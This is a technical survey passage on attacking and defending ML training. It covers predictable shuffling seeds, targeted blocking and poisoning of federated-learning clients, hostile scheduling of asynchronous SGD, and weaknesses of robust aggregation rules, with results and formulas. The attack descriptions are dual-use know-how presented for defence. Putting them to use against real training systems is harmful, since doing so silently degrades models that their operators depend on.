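A training program usually shuffles its data with a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. As in the focused attack, anyone who knows the seed can predict the minibatches. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveys how machine-learning software chooses its seeds. On Linux, PyTorch takes them from the operating system's store of randomness. JAX, another library, requires users to supply their own. Keras starts from a fixed piece of text by default, and its TensorFlow version draws a number between one and a billion, which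 an attacker could find by trying them all. Some programs take the seed from the clock. If the clock counts microseconds, an attacker who can narrow the starting time to a ten-second window has only ten million seeds to try.

An attacker who can set the seed gains limited control over the order of the data by trying many seeds and keeping the one with the most useful shuffle. The focused attack needed a kind of minibatch that turns up about once in 100,000, so trying about that many seeds should be enough to place one at a chosen point in the run, rather than waiting for one to occur by chance. But with ten equally common classes, the probability that a minibatch of 64 images all come from one chosen class is about 10⁻⁶⁴, which is too low for any search through seeds to find one. To get the sorted minibatches that caused most of the damage, an attacker must replace the shuffling program or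 rearrange the data after the shuffle.

Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard to protect the random number generator. It first scans a library's source code for every function that depends on random numbers, directly or through other functions. When the program runs, RNGGuard replaces insecure calls with versions that follow set rules on seeds, algorithms and distributions. Another mode tests the numbers statistically during training, and also works when the source code is not fully available. In tests with PyTorch, enforcing the rules caused a moderate slowdown and the statistical tests caused a significant one, which selective testing could reduce.

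RNGGuard should prevent predictable seeds and catch a crudely faulty generator. Its statistical tests would probably not reveal a deliberately chosen seed, since a good generator's output looks random from any starting point. The tool also protects only the random numbers, so a storage system could still return different examples from the ones the program requested.

### Letting others check a shuffle

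Outsiders could use standard cryptographic methods to check the shuffle itself. The reasoning below is based on how those methods work, not on tests against data-ordering attacks.

The trainer first picks a seed and a long random number and publishes a cryptographic hash of the two. The hash is a short string that does not reveal its input, and nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same hash, so the trainer is now committed to the seed. After training, the trainer reveals both numbers. Anyone can then check them against the hash and run the published shuffling program to obtain the order in which the examples should have appeared.

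The trainer must also commit to the data before choosing the seed. The seed only determines the order in which positions in a list are used. For example, it might put position 3 first, then 1, then 2. A trainer who can still decide which example sits at which position can produce any order of examples from this seed. Publishing a hash of the complete numbered list beforehand prevents this.

A trainer acting alone can still try many seeds before publishing one. Several parties can prevent this by drawing the seed together. Each party picks a random number and publishes a hash of it, and once all the hashes are public, everyone reveals their numbers. The seed is then

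s = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) mod M,

where M is the number of possible seeds. If just one party draws its number at random and keeps it secret until the others have committed, every seed is equally likely. The last party to reveal can still work out the result first and refuse to continue if it dislikes it. The parties therefore need a rule for this case, because a simple restart would give that party a second chance.

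If they make the seed public before training, the host can predict every minibatch and prepare a focused attack. To avoid this, they could send their numbers over an encrypted connection to a training program inside an enclave and publish them only after the run.

Even then, outsiders learn only which order the workers should have used. Confirming that the workers followed it requires further evidence, such as a replay of a logged run. The check also does not cover the timing of updates. If two workers each follow a verified sequence of ten minibatches, the server can apply their twenty updates in 184,756 different orders, and whoever controls the timing can choose among them.

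### Blocking the updates of chosen clients

Dropping updates has a more direct effect than reordering them because it removes gradients from the main sum in the expansion, so the model learns from a different mixture of data. Reordering changes only the correction term. Severi and colleagues dropped updates to suppress a single class in federated learning.

The experiments used handwritten digits (EMNIST) with 100 clients, and clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) and encyclopaedia texts (DBpedia) with 60 clients each. Ten clients took part in each round. In the results below, the same 15 clients held all the training examples of the target class.

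Because encryption hides the updates, the attacker must identify these clients using the list of participants, the successive global models and its own sample of the target class. After each round, it measures how far the model's loss on that sample has fallen and credits the whole change to every participant. It then ranks clients by their average credit over the rounds they joined. Clients that hold the target class tend to rise in this ranking because the loss falls more often when they participate. After 30 rounds, the attacker starts to block the highest-ranked clients and keeps updating the ranking.

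After those 30 rounds, the attacker's top 15 included an average of 10 correct clients on DBpedia, 9 on Fashion-MNIST and 4.75 on EMNIST. Random guessing would average 3.75 on DBpedia and Fashion-MNIST and 2.25 on EMNIST. Severi and colleagues suspect that when no client holding a class takes part, models forget that class more quickly on the more complex data, which gives the attacker a clearer signal.

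On DBpedia, blocking five clients lowered accuracy on the target class from 53% to 6%, and blocking ten lowered it to zero. Blocking five clients at random left it at 54%. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on the target class fell from 55% to 38% with five clients blocked and to 13% with ten. On EMNIST, it fell only from 80% to 71% with 15 blocked. Across these encrypted tests, accuracy over all classes fell by only about 1% on average, so an operator would have to check each class separately to notice the attack.

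The attacker does not need to see the whole network. In one Fashion-MNIST test, an attacker who could observe only 20 of the 60 clients still reduced accuracy on the target class by about 44% of its original value. The effect depends on which clients are visible, because an attacker who sees few clients with data from the target class can block few of them.

Adding a few malicious clients makes the attack stronger. These clients train on target-class examples with false labels and multiply their updates by ten. Blocking five clients and poisoning five lowered accuracy on one DBpedia class to zero, while blocking alone lowered it to 22%. Clipping, a standard defence that scales down any update above a set length, weakens the poisoned updates but does not restore the blocked ones. In an EMNIST test with clipping and unencrypted traffic, blocking seven clients lowered accuracy on the target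 class from 80% to 59%, poisoning seven lowered it to 66%, and doing both lowered it to 40%.

### Up-sampling the remaining clients

The server can defend itself with the attacker's own ranking method. It keeps a sample of the class it wants to protect, identifies the clients that help most with that class, and selects them more often. This is called up-sampling. If n is the number of clients, k the number the server favours and λ the up-sampling factor, each favoured client has a probability of λ/n per draw and each of the others has

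(n − kλ) / (n² − kn).

The experiments used λ = 2. If the server favours 15 of 60 clients, each favoured client's probability of being selected rises from 1/60 to 1/30, and each other client's falls to 1/90. The favoured group then makes up half of the selected clients instead of a quarter.

The table gives accuracy on the target class at the end of training with encrypted traffic. The attacker blocked ten clients and poisoned ten on EMNIST, and blocked five and poisoned five on each of the other two datasets.

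| Target class | No attack | Blocking | Blocking, with up-sampling | Blocking and poisoning | Blocking and poisoning, with up-sampling and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, class 9 | 75% | 58% | 85% | 1% | 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST, class 0 | 47% | 39% | 71% | 2% | 69% |
| DBpedia, class 1 | 87% | 22% | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| DBpedia, class 9 | 60% | 12% | 94% | 0% | 76% |

Accuracy with up-sampling often exceeds accuracy without any attack, but some of this gain may have nothing to do with countering the attack. Few clients held the target class, and Severi and colleagues point out that up-sampling can help such a class even without an attack. A comparison with an unattacked model that also used up-sampling would separate this general benefit from the defence's effect on the attack.

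In these tests, the server has an advantage over the attacker because it sees each client's update, while encryption limits the attacker to the combined result. In some federated systems, a cryptographic protocol also hides individual updates from the server. Up-sampling still worked in that setting, but often less well. When the attacker only blocked updates, accuracy on EMNIST class 9 recovered to 80% instead of 85%. When the attacker could also read the traffic, up-sampling sometimes failed to restore the original accuracy. In an EMNIST test where only nine clients held data from the target class, blocking reduced accuracy from 92% to 25%, and up-sampling raised it to 76%.

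Up-sampling also requires the server to know which group needs protection and to have suitable test data for it. It cannot help if the attacker blocks every client that holds the class. Up-sampling alone is a poor defence against poisoning. On DBpedia class 1, it reached only 5% under the combined attack, compared with 95% when the server also clipped updates.

Asynchronous training could make the right clients easier to find than in these synchronous rounds, because the server applies one update at a time. An attacker who obtained the model just before and just after an update, and saw whose traffic arrived in between, could attribute the change to a single client despite the encryption. The attacker would need frequent copies of the model, perhaps obtained through several enrolled clients. If the server rejects updates above a certain age, delaying an update long enough would have the same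 effect as dropping it.

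## Do limits on delay protect against a hostile schedule?

Limits on delay protect against only some hostile schedules. They can restrict how far a burst of outdated updates pushes the model. They do much less against a host that chooses which minibatches to use, because such a host may not need to add any delay between reading the model and updating it. Most convergence proofs don't cover this attack either, because they assume that delays are independent of the data.

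### How much delay training tolerates

A proof that asynchronous training converges usually assumes that gradients change gradually as the model's parameters change, and that each gradient is correct on average. It also assumes bounded delay, meaning that no update's staleness exceeds some number τ_max. *Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2025) bounds each worker's delay separately, at K times that worker's own minimum. This allows for a worker that is always slow, but not for one that suddenly slows down. If a host pauses a thread whose minimum delay is 10 until the delay reaches 10,000, K must be at least 1,000. Any finite run satisfies such a bound for some number, so the protection depends on how strong the guarantee remains when that number is large.

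Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, worked out the effect of a constant delay d near a minimum of the loss. Let L be the curvature there, meaning the largest second derivative, and x the distance from the minimum. On average, each update then gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηL · x(t−d).

Trying the solution x(t) = z^t leads to z^d · (1 − z) = ηL. The model settles only if every z that solves this equation has an absolute value below 1. At the limit, one solution has an absolute value of exactly 1 and can be written z = e^(iθ). The left side then has length 2 sin(θ/2), and it is a positive real number, as ηL must be, when θ = π/(2d+1). Training is therefore stable only if

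ηL < 2 sin(π / (2(2d+1))).

The limit on the learning rate times L is 2 without delay, 1 for a delay of one, about 0.15 for a delay of ten and about 0.016 for a delay of a hundred. In the earlier example with the loss x²/2, L is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, so the product is 0.5. The limit is 0.62 for a delay of two and 0.45 for a delay of three, so one more step of delay makes a stable run unstable. Starting from x = 8 with a delay of three, x swings to −10, then 12, then about −14.

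Giladi and colleagues checked the formula on VGG-11, an image network they had trained on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 epochs without delay. They then introduced a delay and continued training at various learning rates. The highest rate at which the model stayed in its minimum was inversely proportional to the delay, as predicted. In their calculations, the same relation held for the average delay when delays varied at random. Ordinary momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, lowered the limit further.

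These delays were constant or random, not chosen by an attacker. A host that can raise the delay should be able to push a model out of the minimum it has settled in, but the formula gives the host no way to control where the model goes next.

Convergence proofs require smaller steps than stability alone does. *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) covers quadratic losses with a constant delay and requires ηL to be at most 1/(20(d+1)). For a delay of ten, the bound is about 0.0045, or 1/33 of the stability limit.

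### An adversary in charge of the schedule

In *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory*, Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov also let the adversarial scheduler permanently stop all but one thread. The loss is strongly convex, so it has a single minimum and curves upwards everywhere.

Their lower bound uses two threads and the loss x²/2. Both threads compute a gradient at the same point, and the adversary pauses one while the other trains. Suppose they start at x = 8 with a learning rate of 0.1 and no noise. After 290 steps, the active thread has brought x almost to zero. The paused thread then applies its old step of −0.8 and moves x to −0.8. The active thread was already that close to zero after 22 steps, so the adversary has slowed training by a factor of about thirteen. It can repeat this for as long as training lasts. With a fixed learning rate, the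 slowdown grows in proportion to the delay.

A smaller learning rate limits the damage, but earlier proofs still allowed for a slowdown proportional to the maximum delay, τ_max. Alistarh and colleagues reduce this to the order of √(τ_max · n), where n is the number of threads. This is possible because each thread works on only one update at a time, so the adversary can make a few updates very old but not most of them. With eight threads and a maximum delay of 10,000, the factor falls from 10,000 to about 283, ignoring constants.

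The guarantee requires a learning rate of

η = cε / (M² + 4LM · √(ε · τ_max · n · p)),

where c measures how strongly the loss curves upwards, M bounds the typical size of a gradient, p is the number of parameters and ε is the squared distance from the minimum that counts as success. The user must therefore know τ_max in advance. A host that can pause a thread for the whole run makes τ_max as large as the run itself. For the 350 epochs in the thread-scheduling experiments, with 64 images per minibatch and eight threads sharing each pass, that is about 273,000 updates, and √(τ_max · n) is about 1,480. For a network with ten million parameters, √p adds a factor of about 3,200. A learning rate that small would hardly train anything, and the theorem does not cover neural networks anyway, because their losses are not convex.

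The theorem also guarantees only that the model will probably come close to the minimum at some point, and the adversary may drive it away afterwards. To protect the finished model, Alistarh and colleagues run a series of epochs, halve the learning rate after each, and accept an update only in the epoch in which it was computed. When the model first comes close to the minimum in the last epoch, at most n − 1 older updates are still waiting to be applied, and by then each can move the model only slightly. The published proof of this part is a sketch and does not analyse updates computed after that moment.

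An adversary in this setting can slow training or leave the model further from the single minimum. The theorem doesn't cover a host that wants the model to make a particular error, such as assigning more images to one class. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues draw the same distinction and describe the earlier work as a study of denial of service. But the two aims overlap at the end of a run, because if training stops just after the stale step to −0.8, the customer receives the damaged model.

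### Delays that depend on the data

Dahan and Levy also assume sample-arrival independence: the delays in the system are independent of the data samples. They call this a standard assumption. It ensures that the gradients arriving at the server are still a fair sample. If z is the minibatch behind an update and f is the loss over all the data, then

E[g(w; z) | the update arrives now] = ∇f(w).

The left side is the gradient at w, the point where the worker computed it, averaged over the minibatches that could have led to an arrival at this moment. If arrival depends on z, the two sides can differ.

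A host that picks threads by the contents of their minibatches breaks this assumption. In the earlier model, two equally common examples pull x towards 0 and 8. The average gradient is zero at x = 4, so training should stay near there. If each thread draws an example before it reads the model, the host can hold threads that have drawn the example pulling towards 8 until it has nine of them. At the end of training, it lets them read, compute and write one at a time. With a learning rate of 0.1, x moves from 4 to 8 − 4 · 0.9⁹, or about 6.45. All nine gradients are correct and have a staleness of zero, so a limit on staleness would not reject any of them.

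Theorists noticed the weak point long before anyone proposed an attack. According to *Improved asynchronous parallel optimization analysis for stochastic incremental methods* (2018), Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis pointed out in 1989 that their analysis needed scheduling to be independent of the randomness in SGD. *Perturbed Iterate Analysis for Asynchronous Stochastic Optimization* (2015) explains how the dependence arises without an attacker. Samples that involve few parameters take less time to process, so they are over-represented among the early arrivals. To avoid this, the paper numbers samples in the order threads draw them, not the order threads finish them. *ASAGA* (2016) calls the hidden assumption about computing time a "fundamental flaw" and numbers updates by when a thread finishes reading the model. This works only if the way a thread reads the model does not depend on the sample.

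Alistarh and colleagues number updates by when they first write to the model, which the adversary controls. Their proof then averages over the next gradient as if it were a fair sample given everything that came before. That step appears to fail if the adversary uses its knowledge of the threads' random choices to decide which gradient goes next, as in the example with nine threads. The upper bound may therefore hold only against an adversary that ignores the contents of the minibatches.

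*Bringing Order to Asynchronous SGD* (2026) tries to handle the dependence. It simulates workers on which some samples become available only after a longer delay. The simulation is meant to reflect natural differences in computing time, and it preserves the overall proportions of slow and fast samples, which an attacker could also change.

### Barriers, restarts and fixed orders

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues discuss several restrictions on scheduling but do not measure how well the restrictions protect a model or how much they slow training. The table covers their three attacks. Its answers on barriers, restarts and server-held learning rates follow their analysis, and the others are inferences from how each method works.

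| Restriction | Stops an old learning rate? | Stops an old rate with a chosen minibatch? | Stops many updates from one state? | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier after each epoch | Yes | Yes | No | Fast workers wait once per epoch |
| Restart of late workers | No | No | Only with a tight limit | Some lost work |
| Discarding old updates | No | Not if the worker draws data first | Only with a tight limit | Small or none if well tuned |
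| Learning rate on a single server | Yes | Yes | No | Slightly more work for the server |
| Fixed order of updates | Yes | Yes | Yes | All workers slow to the pace of the slowest |
| Smaller steps for older updates | No | No | Weakens it | Potentially large |

A barrier makes threads wait for each other after each epoch, and the time lost depends on how the workers divide the data. In the earlier example, workers A and B need one second per gradient and C needs ten. If they share one pass of 781 minibatches, an epoch takes about 372 seconds, and A and B then wait at most ten seconds for C, less than 3% of the epoch. If each worker makes its own full pass, A and B are idle for nine-tenths of the time. A host can also stop training by pausing one thread at the barrier, but the customer would notice that.

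The epoch rule of Alistarh and colleagues avoids the waiting because late updates don't count. To stop a thread from applying an old learning rate, the program must check which epoch the rate belongs to, not when the thread computed its gradient. It must also make the check and the write a single operation, or the host could pause the thread between them and release it much later. Alistarh and colleagues suggest a processor instruction that writes only if the epoch counter has not changed, or a separate copy of the model for each epoch.

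A limit on staleness works within epochs too. In *Ringmaster ASGD* (Maranjyan, Tyurin and Richtárik, 2025), the server ignores any gradient with a staleness of R or more, and the worker starts again from the current model. In another version, workers abandon such computations before finishing them. With R = 1 the method is ordinary sequential SGD, and with no limit it is ordinary asynchronous SGD. The limit is meant to speed up training. Maranjyan argues that old gradients add no useful information and can do harm, and the method achieves the best possible worst-case running time even when workers' speeds change unpredictably. A well-chosen R should therefore do little to slow training, but the proof still assumes that each gradient is a fair sample.

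A burst of updates computed from one state need not be unusually stale. When n equally fast workers take turns, every update has a staleness of n − 1, because each of the other workers has updated the model in the meantime. If the host instead makes all n workers read the same state and releases them in turn, the staleness runs from 0 to n − 1. An R large enough for normal training therefore admits the whole burst. Restarting any thread that has fallen more than P updates behind has the same problem. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expect it to help only if P is smaller than the number of attack threads, and say P would need careful tuning.

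The order in which a worker draws its data and reads the model may matter more than the limit itself. In both programs that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues used, a thread draws its minibatch before it reads the model, so it can hold a suitable minibatch for any length of time without becoming stale. If it had to read the model first, the wait would count towards its staleness. Suppose 400 workers train with a limit of R = 400 and minibatches of 32 images, and 0.33% of the minibatches are uneven enough for the stale-parameter attack. If all the workers read the same model state and each draws a minibatch, only one or two will draw a suitable one. The experiments used at least 100 threads at that level of unevenness, and by the time the host had collected that many, the earliest updates would have expired. Reading the model first is untested as a defence, and loading minibatches in advance would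 weaken it, because the host could see them before the worker reads the model.

A limit on delay causes late updates to be dropped, so the host can also use the limit to distort the training data. Suppose the host lets a minibatch of 64 images through only if at least seven are from a chosen class. By the binomial formula, it rejects about 54% of minibatches, and the class makes up 13.3% of the images in the rest instead of 10%. The model would train on mildly distorted data throughout the run, even though every accepted update was recent. An operator could look for this by counting discarded updates and checking which data they came from.

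Restarting all workers at once creates a different weakness. In Throttle, the method of Otsuka and colleagues, the server discards all work in progress at the end of a round and restarts every worker from the same model. This stops updates from carrying over into the next round, but a round ends only when every worker has reported, so the host can keep it open indefinitely by pausing a single worker.

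If the order of updates is fully fixed, the host can only stall. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues mention Cyclades, a system for deterministic asynchronous training, but note that it relies on sparse data, where each example affects only a few parameters. This makes it unsuitable for neural networks. A server could instead accept updates strictly in rotation, but with workers A, B and C it would then apply three gradients every ten seconds, as in synchronous training, instead of 21.

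### Step sizes that shrink with delay

The stability formula suggests a simple correction. If a learning rate η₀ is just stable without delay, Giladi and colleagues recommend about

η = πη₀ / (4(d + 0.5))

for a delay of d. At a delay of ten, this is 7.5% of the original rate. But the user has to choose d beforehand, and a host can create longer delays than the user expected.

The server can avoid this problem by weighting each update according to its actual staleness, for instance by dividing it by the staleness plus one. No published test shows how this would perform against the thread attack, but a rough estimate is possible. If 100 updates computed from one state arrive in turn, the k-th has the weight 1/k, and the total weight is

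1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2,

instead of 100. With the loss x²/2, a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at x = 8, the unweighted burst would throw the model to −72. The weighted one moves it to about 3.8, which is closer to the minimum than before. More threads would hardly help the attacker, because the total grows only with the logarithm of their number. Reaching a total weight of 100 would take about 10⁴³ updates.

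This protection slows honest training. When 100 equally fast workers take turns, every update has a staleness of 99 and a weight of 1/100. A full rotation then has a total weight of 1, so it moves the model about as far as one synchronous step would. The burst has a total weight of 5.2, about five times that of an ordinary rotation, whereas without weighting the two would be equal. Raising the learning rate to recover the lost speed also strengthens the burst, which regains its full effect at roughly nineteen times the original rate.

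Weighting updates by staleness does not protect against fresh updates. The nine threads that moved x from 4 to 6.45 would keep their full weight, and so would a thread that reads the current model but multiplies its gradient by an old learning rate. Keeping the learning rate on the server would solve only the problem of the old rate.

The weighting also lets the host reduce the influence of particular workers. A worker that the host holds back for 99 updates counts one hundredth as much as a prompt one. If that worker has most of the examples of some class, the model will learn less about the class, even though no update was false and the server discarded none.

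## Why do robust aggregation rules rely on synchronous rounds?

Robust aggregation rules limit the effect of false updates by comparing the workers' updates with one another. The comparison works only if the server has the updates at the same time, the workers computed them from the same model, and most of those workers are honest. Synchronous rounds are meant to meet all three conditions. In asynchronous training, updates arrive one at a time and are computed from different versions of the model, and a host that delays honest workers can also leave them in the minority among the updates being compared.

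### How the rules combine a round of updates

Suppose five workers send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100 for a model with one parameter. The mean is 20.8, although four of the updates are near 1. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no fixed weighted average withstands even one Byzantine worker. If that worker knows the other four updates, which add up to 4, it can set the mean to any value, for example to −5 by sending −29.

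The coordinate-wise median sorts the values for each parameter separately and takes the middle one, which here is 1.0 and would still be 1.0 if the false value were a million. The trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest values, where f is the assumed number of Byzantine workers, and averages the rest. With f = 1, that leaves 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 1.03.

Both rules treat each parameter separately, and *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker can exploit this. If a false update differs from the honest one by only 0.01 in each of ten million parameters, the Euclidean distance between them is about 32.

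The geometric median treats each update as a whole. It is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the updates. With a single parameter it equals the ordinary median, and with more parameters the server has to approximate it in repeated steps. The distances are not squared, because minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the mean.

In Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, the server scores each update and applies the one with the lowest score. The score is the sum of the squared distances to the update's n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, which is two neighbours for n = 5 and f = 1. If the updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, each 1.0 scores 0² + 0.1² = 0.01, 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and 100 scores about 19,600. The score leaves out distant neighbours because some Byzantine workers could otherwise send extreme values to shift the centre of all the updates while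 another sent an update at that centre. Krum originally needed 2f + 2 < n, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a small change that lets it work whenever f < n/2.

Centred clipping, from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, starts from a reference point v, by default the result of the previous round. The server measures how far each update xᵢ lies from v, shortens any difference longer than a radius r to that length, and adds the average difference to v:

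v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, r / |xᵢ − v|).

With v = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the five differences become 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the result is 1.06. A single update can shift the result from the reference point by at most r/n, which is 0.1 here.

### What counts as a robust aggregator

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a common standard for such rules, which Otsuka and colleagues still use. Write ĝ for the rule's output and ḡ for the average of the honest updates. A rule is robust if

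E|ĝ − ḡ|² ≤ c · δ · ρ².

The left side is the expected squared error. On the right, δ is again the fraction of Byzantine workers, which must stay below a limit of at most one half. The term ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between any two honest updates. The constant c depends on the rule, and a smaller c means a more accurate rule.

If there are no Byzantine workers, the right side is zero and the rule must return the honest average exactly. The same holds if all honest updates are identical, because false ones are then easy to identify. In other cases, the attacker can send false updates that fall within the spread of the honest ones, and no rule can guarantee an error below roughly δρ².

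The plain median doesn't meet this standard. If honest updates are +1 or −1 with equal probability, their mean is close to 0, but the median of an odd number of them is always +1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this problem in training on handwritten digits, with no attacker and each class half as common as the one before. With the median, the geometric median or Krum, the model learned only the two most common classes, which made up 75% of the data.

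*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar definition that the median does meet. This definition limits the squared error to κ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. Ignoring constants, the best possible κ is f/(n − 2f). With 20 workers, this is 0.125 for two Byzantine workers, 0.75 for six and 4.5 for nine, while the median's κ is about 1.3, 3.1 and 30. The guarantee therefore weakens well before half the workers are Byzantine.

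### Honest updates from an old model

A server uses the median of its workers' gradients to minimise the loss x²/2, whose gradient is x. The model is at x = 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. All five workers are honest, but only two have computed their gradients at the current model. The other three still hold gradients from x = 10, so the server receives 1, 1, 10, 10 and 10. The median is 10, and the step moves the model to −4. The loss rises from 0.5 to 8 because the rule has treated the two up-to-date gradients as outliers.

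The table gives the calculated results for both invented examples. Krum and the trimmed mean use f = 1. Centred clipping uses r = 0.5. Its reference point is 0.8 in the first example and 2 in the second, as if the model had just moved from 2 to 1.

| Rule | Result for 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 100 | Result for 1, 1, 10, 10, 10 | Model after the second result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.8 | 6.4 | −2.2 |
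| Median | 1.0 | 10 | −4 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | 7 | −2.5 |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | 10 | −4 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 10 | −4 |
| Centred clipping | 1.06 | 2.1 | −0.05 |

Four of the five robust rules do worse than the plain mean in the second example. The fifth, centred clipping, does well because its reference point comes from the recent past rather than the current majority. But it loses this benefit if three more gradients from x = 10 arrive in each of the next two rounds. The model then moves to −1.15 and then to −2.3, because the stale majority keeps the reference point above 2 after the true gradient has turned negative.

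Even a perfect rule would not solve the problem, because a robust aggregator, as defined above, should approximate the average of the honest updates it receives. With δ = 0 that average is 6.4, while the correct gradient at the current model is 1, so the step still takes the model past the minimum to −2.2. In a synchronous round the average and the correct gradient should nearly agree, because the server broadcasts one model and every honest worker computes its gradient at that model. Blanchard and colleagues and Allouah and colleagues both include this step in their procedures, and Throttle's restarts serve the same purpose.

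Staleness also lets real attackers introduce larger errors. The squared distance between any two honest updates is at most 0.04 in the first example but reaches 81 in the second, so the permitted error for a given share of Byzantine workers is about 2,000 times larger. In the second example, a false update of 10 would look exactly like a late honest one.

### Updates that arrive one at a time

An asynchronous server has nothing to compare a new update with. The median of one value is that value, so if the update of 100 arrives alone, the server applies 100.

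If the server waits for every worker, a host can stall training by delaying one of them. Blanchard and colleagues avoid the wait by counting a missing update as zero. They can do this because they assume synchronous communication, under which only a Byzantine worker fails to report in time, and they list stalled processes among the causes of Byzantine failure. But a host that delays three of five honest workers would turn the gradients 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 into 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The median is then 0, so the model does not change.

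Nor can the server process each update with a fixed formula and let the results add up to a robust average. Otsuka and colleagues prove that this is impossible without additional information, and a simple case shows why. Suppose that the formula is h, that four honest workers send x and that a Byzantine worker sends y. The honest updates are identical, so a robust rule must return exactly x:

(4h(x) + h(y)) / 5 = x, for every y.

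This can hold only if h(y) is the same for every y, in which case the result never depends on the updates. The server therefore needs an outside reference, such as the point v in centred clipping. Karimireddy and colleagues note that a single clipping step is compatible with asynchronous updates, and several later methods build on references of this kind.

Rounds also protect against some scheduling attacks directly. The median and other rules that use only the current round give the same result whatever the order of updates within it. A burst of updates from one state becomes a single step, so its effect can't build up as it does in asynchronous training. If a thread returns with a learning rate 100 times too large, its update should stand out like the 100 in the first example, as long as most of the other updates in the round are normal. These are inferences from how the rules work, not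 results of tests against a hostile host.

### A majority that depends on the schedule

No rule can guarantee a good result if half or more of the workers are Byzantine. The guarantees are stated in terms of the number of Byzantine workers, but the result of a given step depends on the share of Byzantine updates among those the server combines.

Suppose three of ten workers are Byzantine and the server uses the first five updates to arrive. A host that cooperates with the Byzantine workers can let through all three of their updates and only two honest ones. The attackers then control the median, although they make up only 30% of the workers. They can achieve a similar effect without the host's help by flooding the server with updates, if the server groups the latest updates regardless of who sent them.

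To keep an honest majority under any schedule, the server must wait for at least 2f + 1 different workers. It can't insist on more than n − f, or the Byzantine workers could halt training by staying silent. Both conditions hold only if

n − f ≥ 2f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1.

The server therefore tolerates Byzantine behaviour from just under a third of the workers, instead of just under half. With ten workers and three attackers, it would wait for seven updates. The host could still reduce the majority to four honest updates against three malicious ones, which raises the best possible κ from 0.75 to 3.

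This calculation doesn't count honest workers with stale gradients. In the earlier example every worker was honest, and three late ones were enough to skew the median. To protect against both faulty and late workers, the server would have to count late workers as faulty too, but the host decides how many workers are late.

### Small biases repeated over many rounds

Even in synchronous rounds with an honest majority, an attacker can do damage by staying inconspicuous. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which the honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which lies within the honest range but has the opposite sign to the honest mean. One such step does little harm, but the errors add up if the attackers repeat it in every round.

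Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a rule can't prevent this if it doesn't track which worker sent what in earlier rounds. An attacker can keep such a rule's error at around δσ²/μ or more, however long training lasts. Here σ² is the variance of an honest gradient and μ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards.

Their remedy is worker momentum. Each worker sends a running average m of its gradients instead of the latest gradient g:

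m(t) = (1 − β) · g(t) + β · m(t−1).

Random errors largely cancel in this average, but a constant bias remains. If honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1, a bias of 0.5 is hard to spot in one round. With β = 0.99, the standard deviation of the averages eventually falls to about 0.07, so the same bias lies about seven standard deviations from the honest mean. A robust rule can then limit its effect much more easily. However, *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) showed that attackers can redesign known attacks to get around centred clipping.

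Worker momentum doesn't solve the problem of stale honest updates and can make it worse. Suppose β is 0.9 and the momentum of three workers settled at 10 while the model was near x = 10. The host pauses them until the model settles near x = 1. When they resume, they read the current model and correctly compute the gradient 1, but each sends 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 1 = 9.1. If the other two workers send values near 1, the median is 9.1 and a step of 0.5 moves the model from 1 to −3.55. Without momentum, all five would have sent about 1. A limit on staleness would not catch this, because the three workers used the latest model.

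Karimireddy and colleagues also assume that the same workers remain Byzantine throughout training. If different workers can be Byzantine in each round, their lower bound applies to every method, including those that use history. A host that delays different honest workers each time creates a similar difficulty, because no worker has a consistent record of bad updates. The analogy is loose because the theorem lets Byzantine workers send anything, while a delayed honest worker can only send a genuine old gradient.

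Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, move momentum to the server, which applies it after the robust rule. Workers then keep no record between rounds, so a worker that returns after a pause and reads the current model brings no old gradients with it. They chose this design partly for devices that take part only occasionally. But the server averages only after the rule has combined the updates, so the rule still receives noisy gradients, which can mask small biases. Momentum can also accumulate the rule's errors.

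### Strong attacks and uneven data

In recent benchmarks, these rules often perform poorly even in full rounds, where every client takes part, especially when clients hold different kinds of data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks in full rounds. The table gives the defences' average accuracy under model poisoning when clients send one gradient per round.

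| Rule | MNIST, even data | MNIST, uneven data | CIFAR-10, even data | CIFAR-10, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 71.2% | 47.0% | 57.4% | 51.1% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 71.4% | 61.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 62.6% | 56.1% |
| Geometric median | 66.2% | 45.3% | 66.7% | 63.4% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 65.8% | 43.9% |
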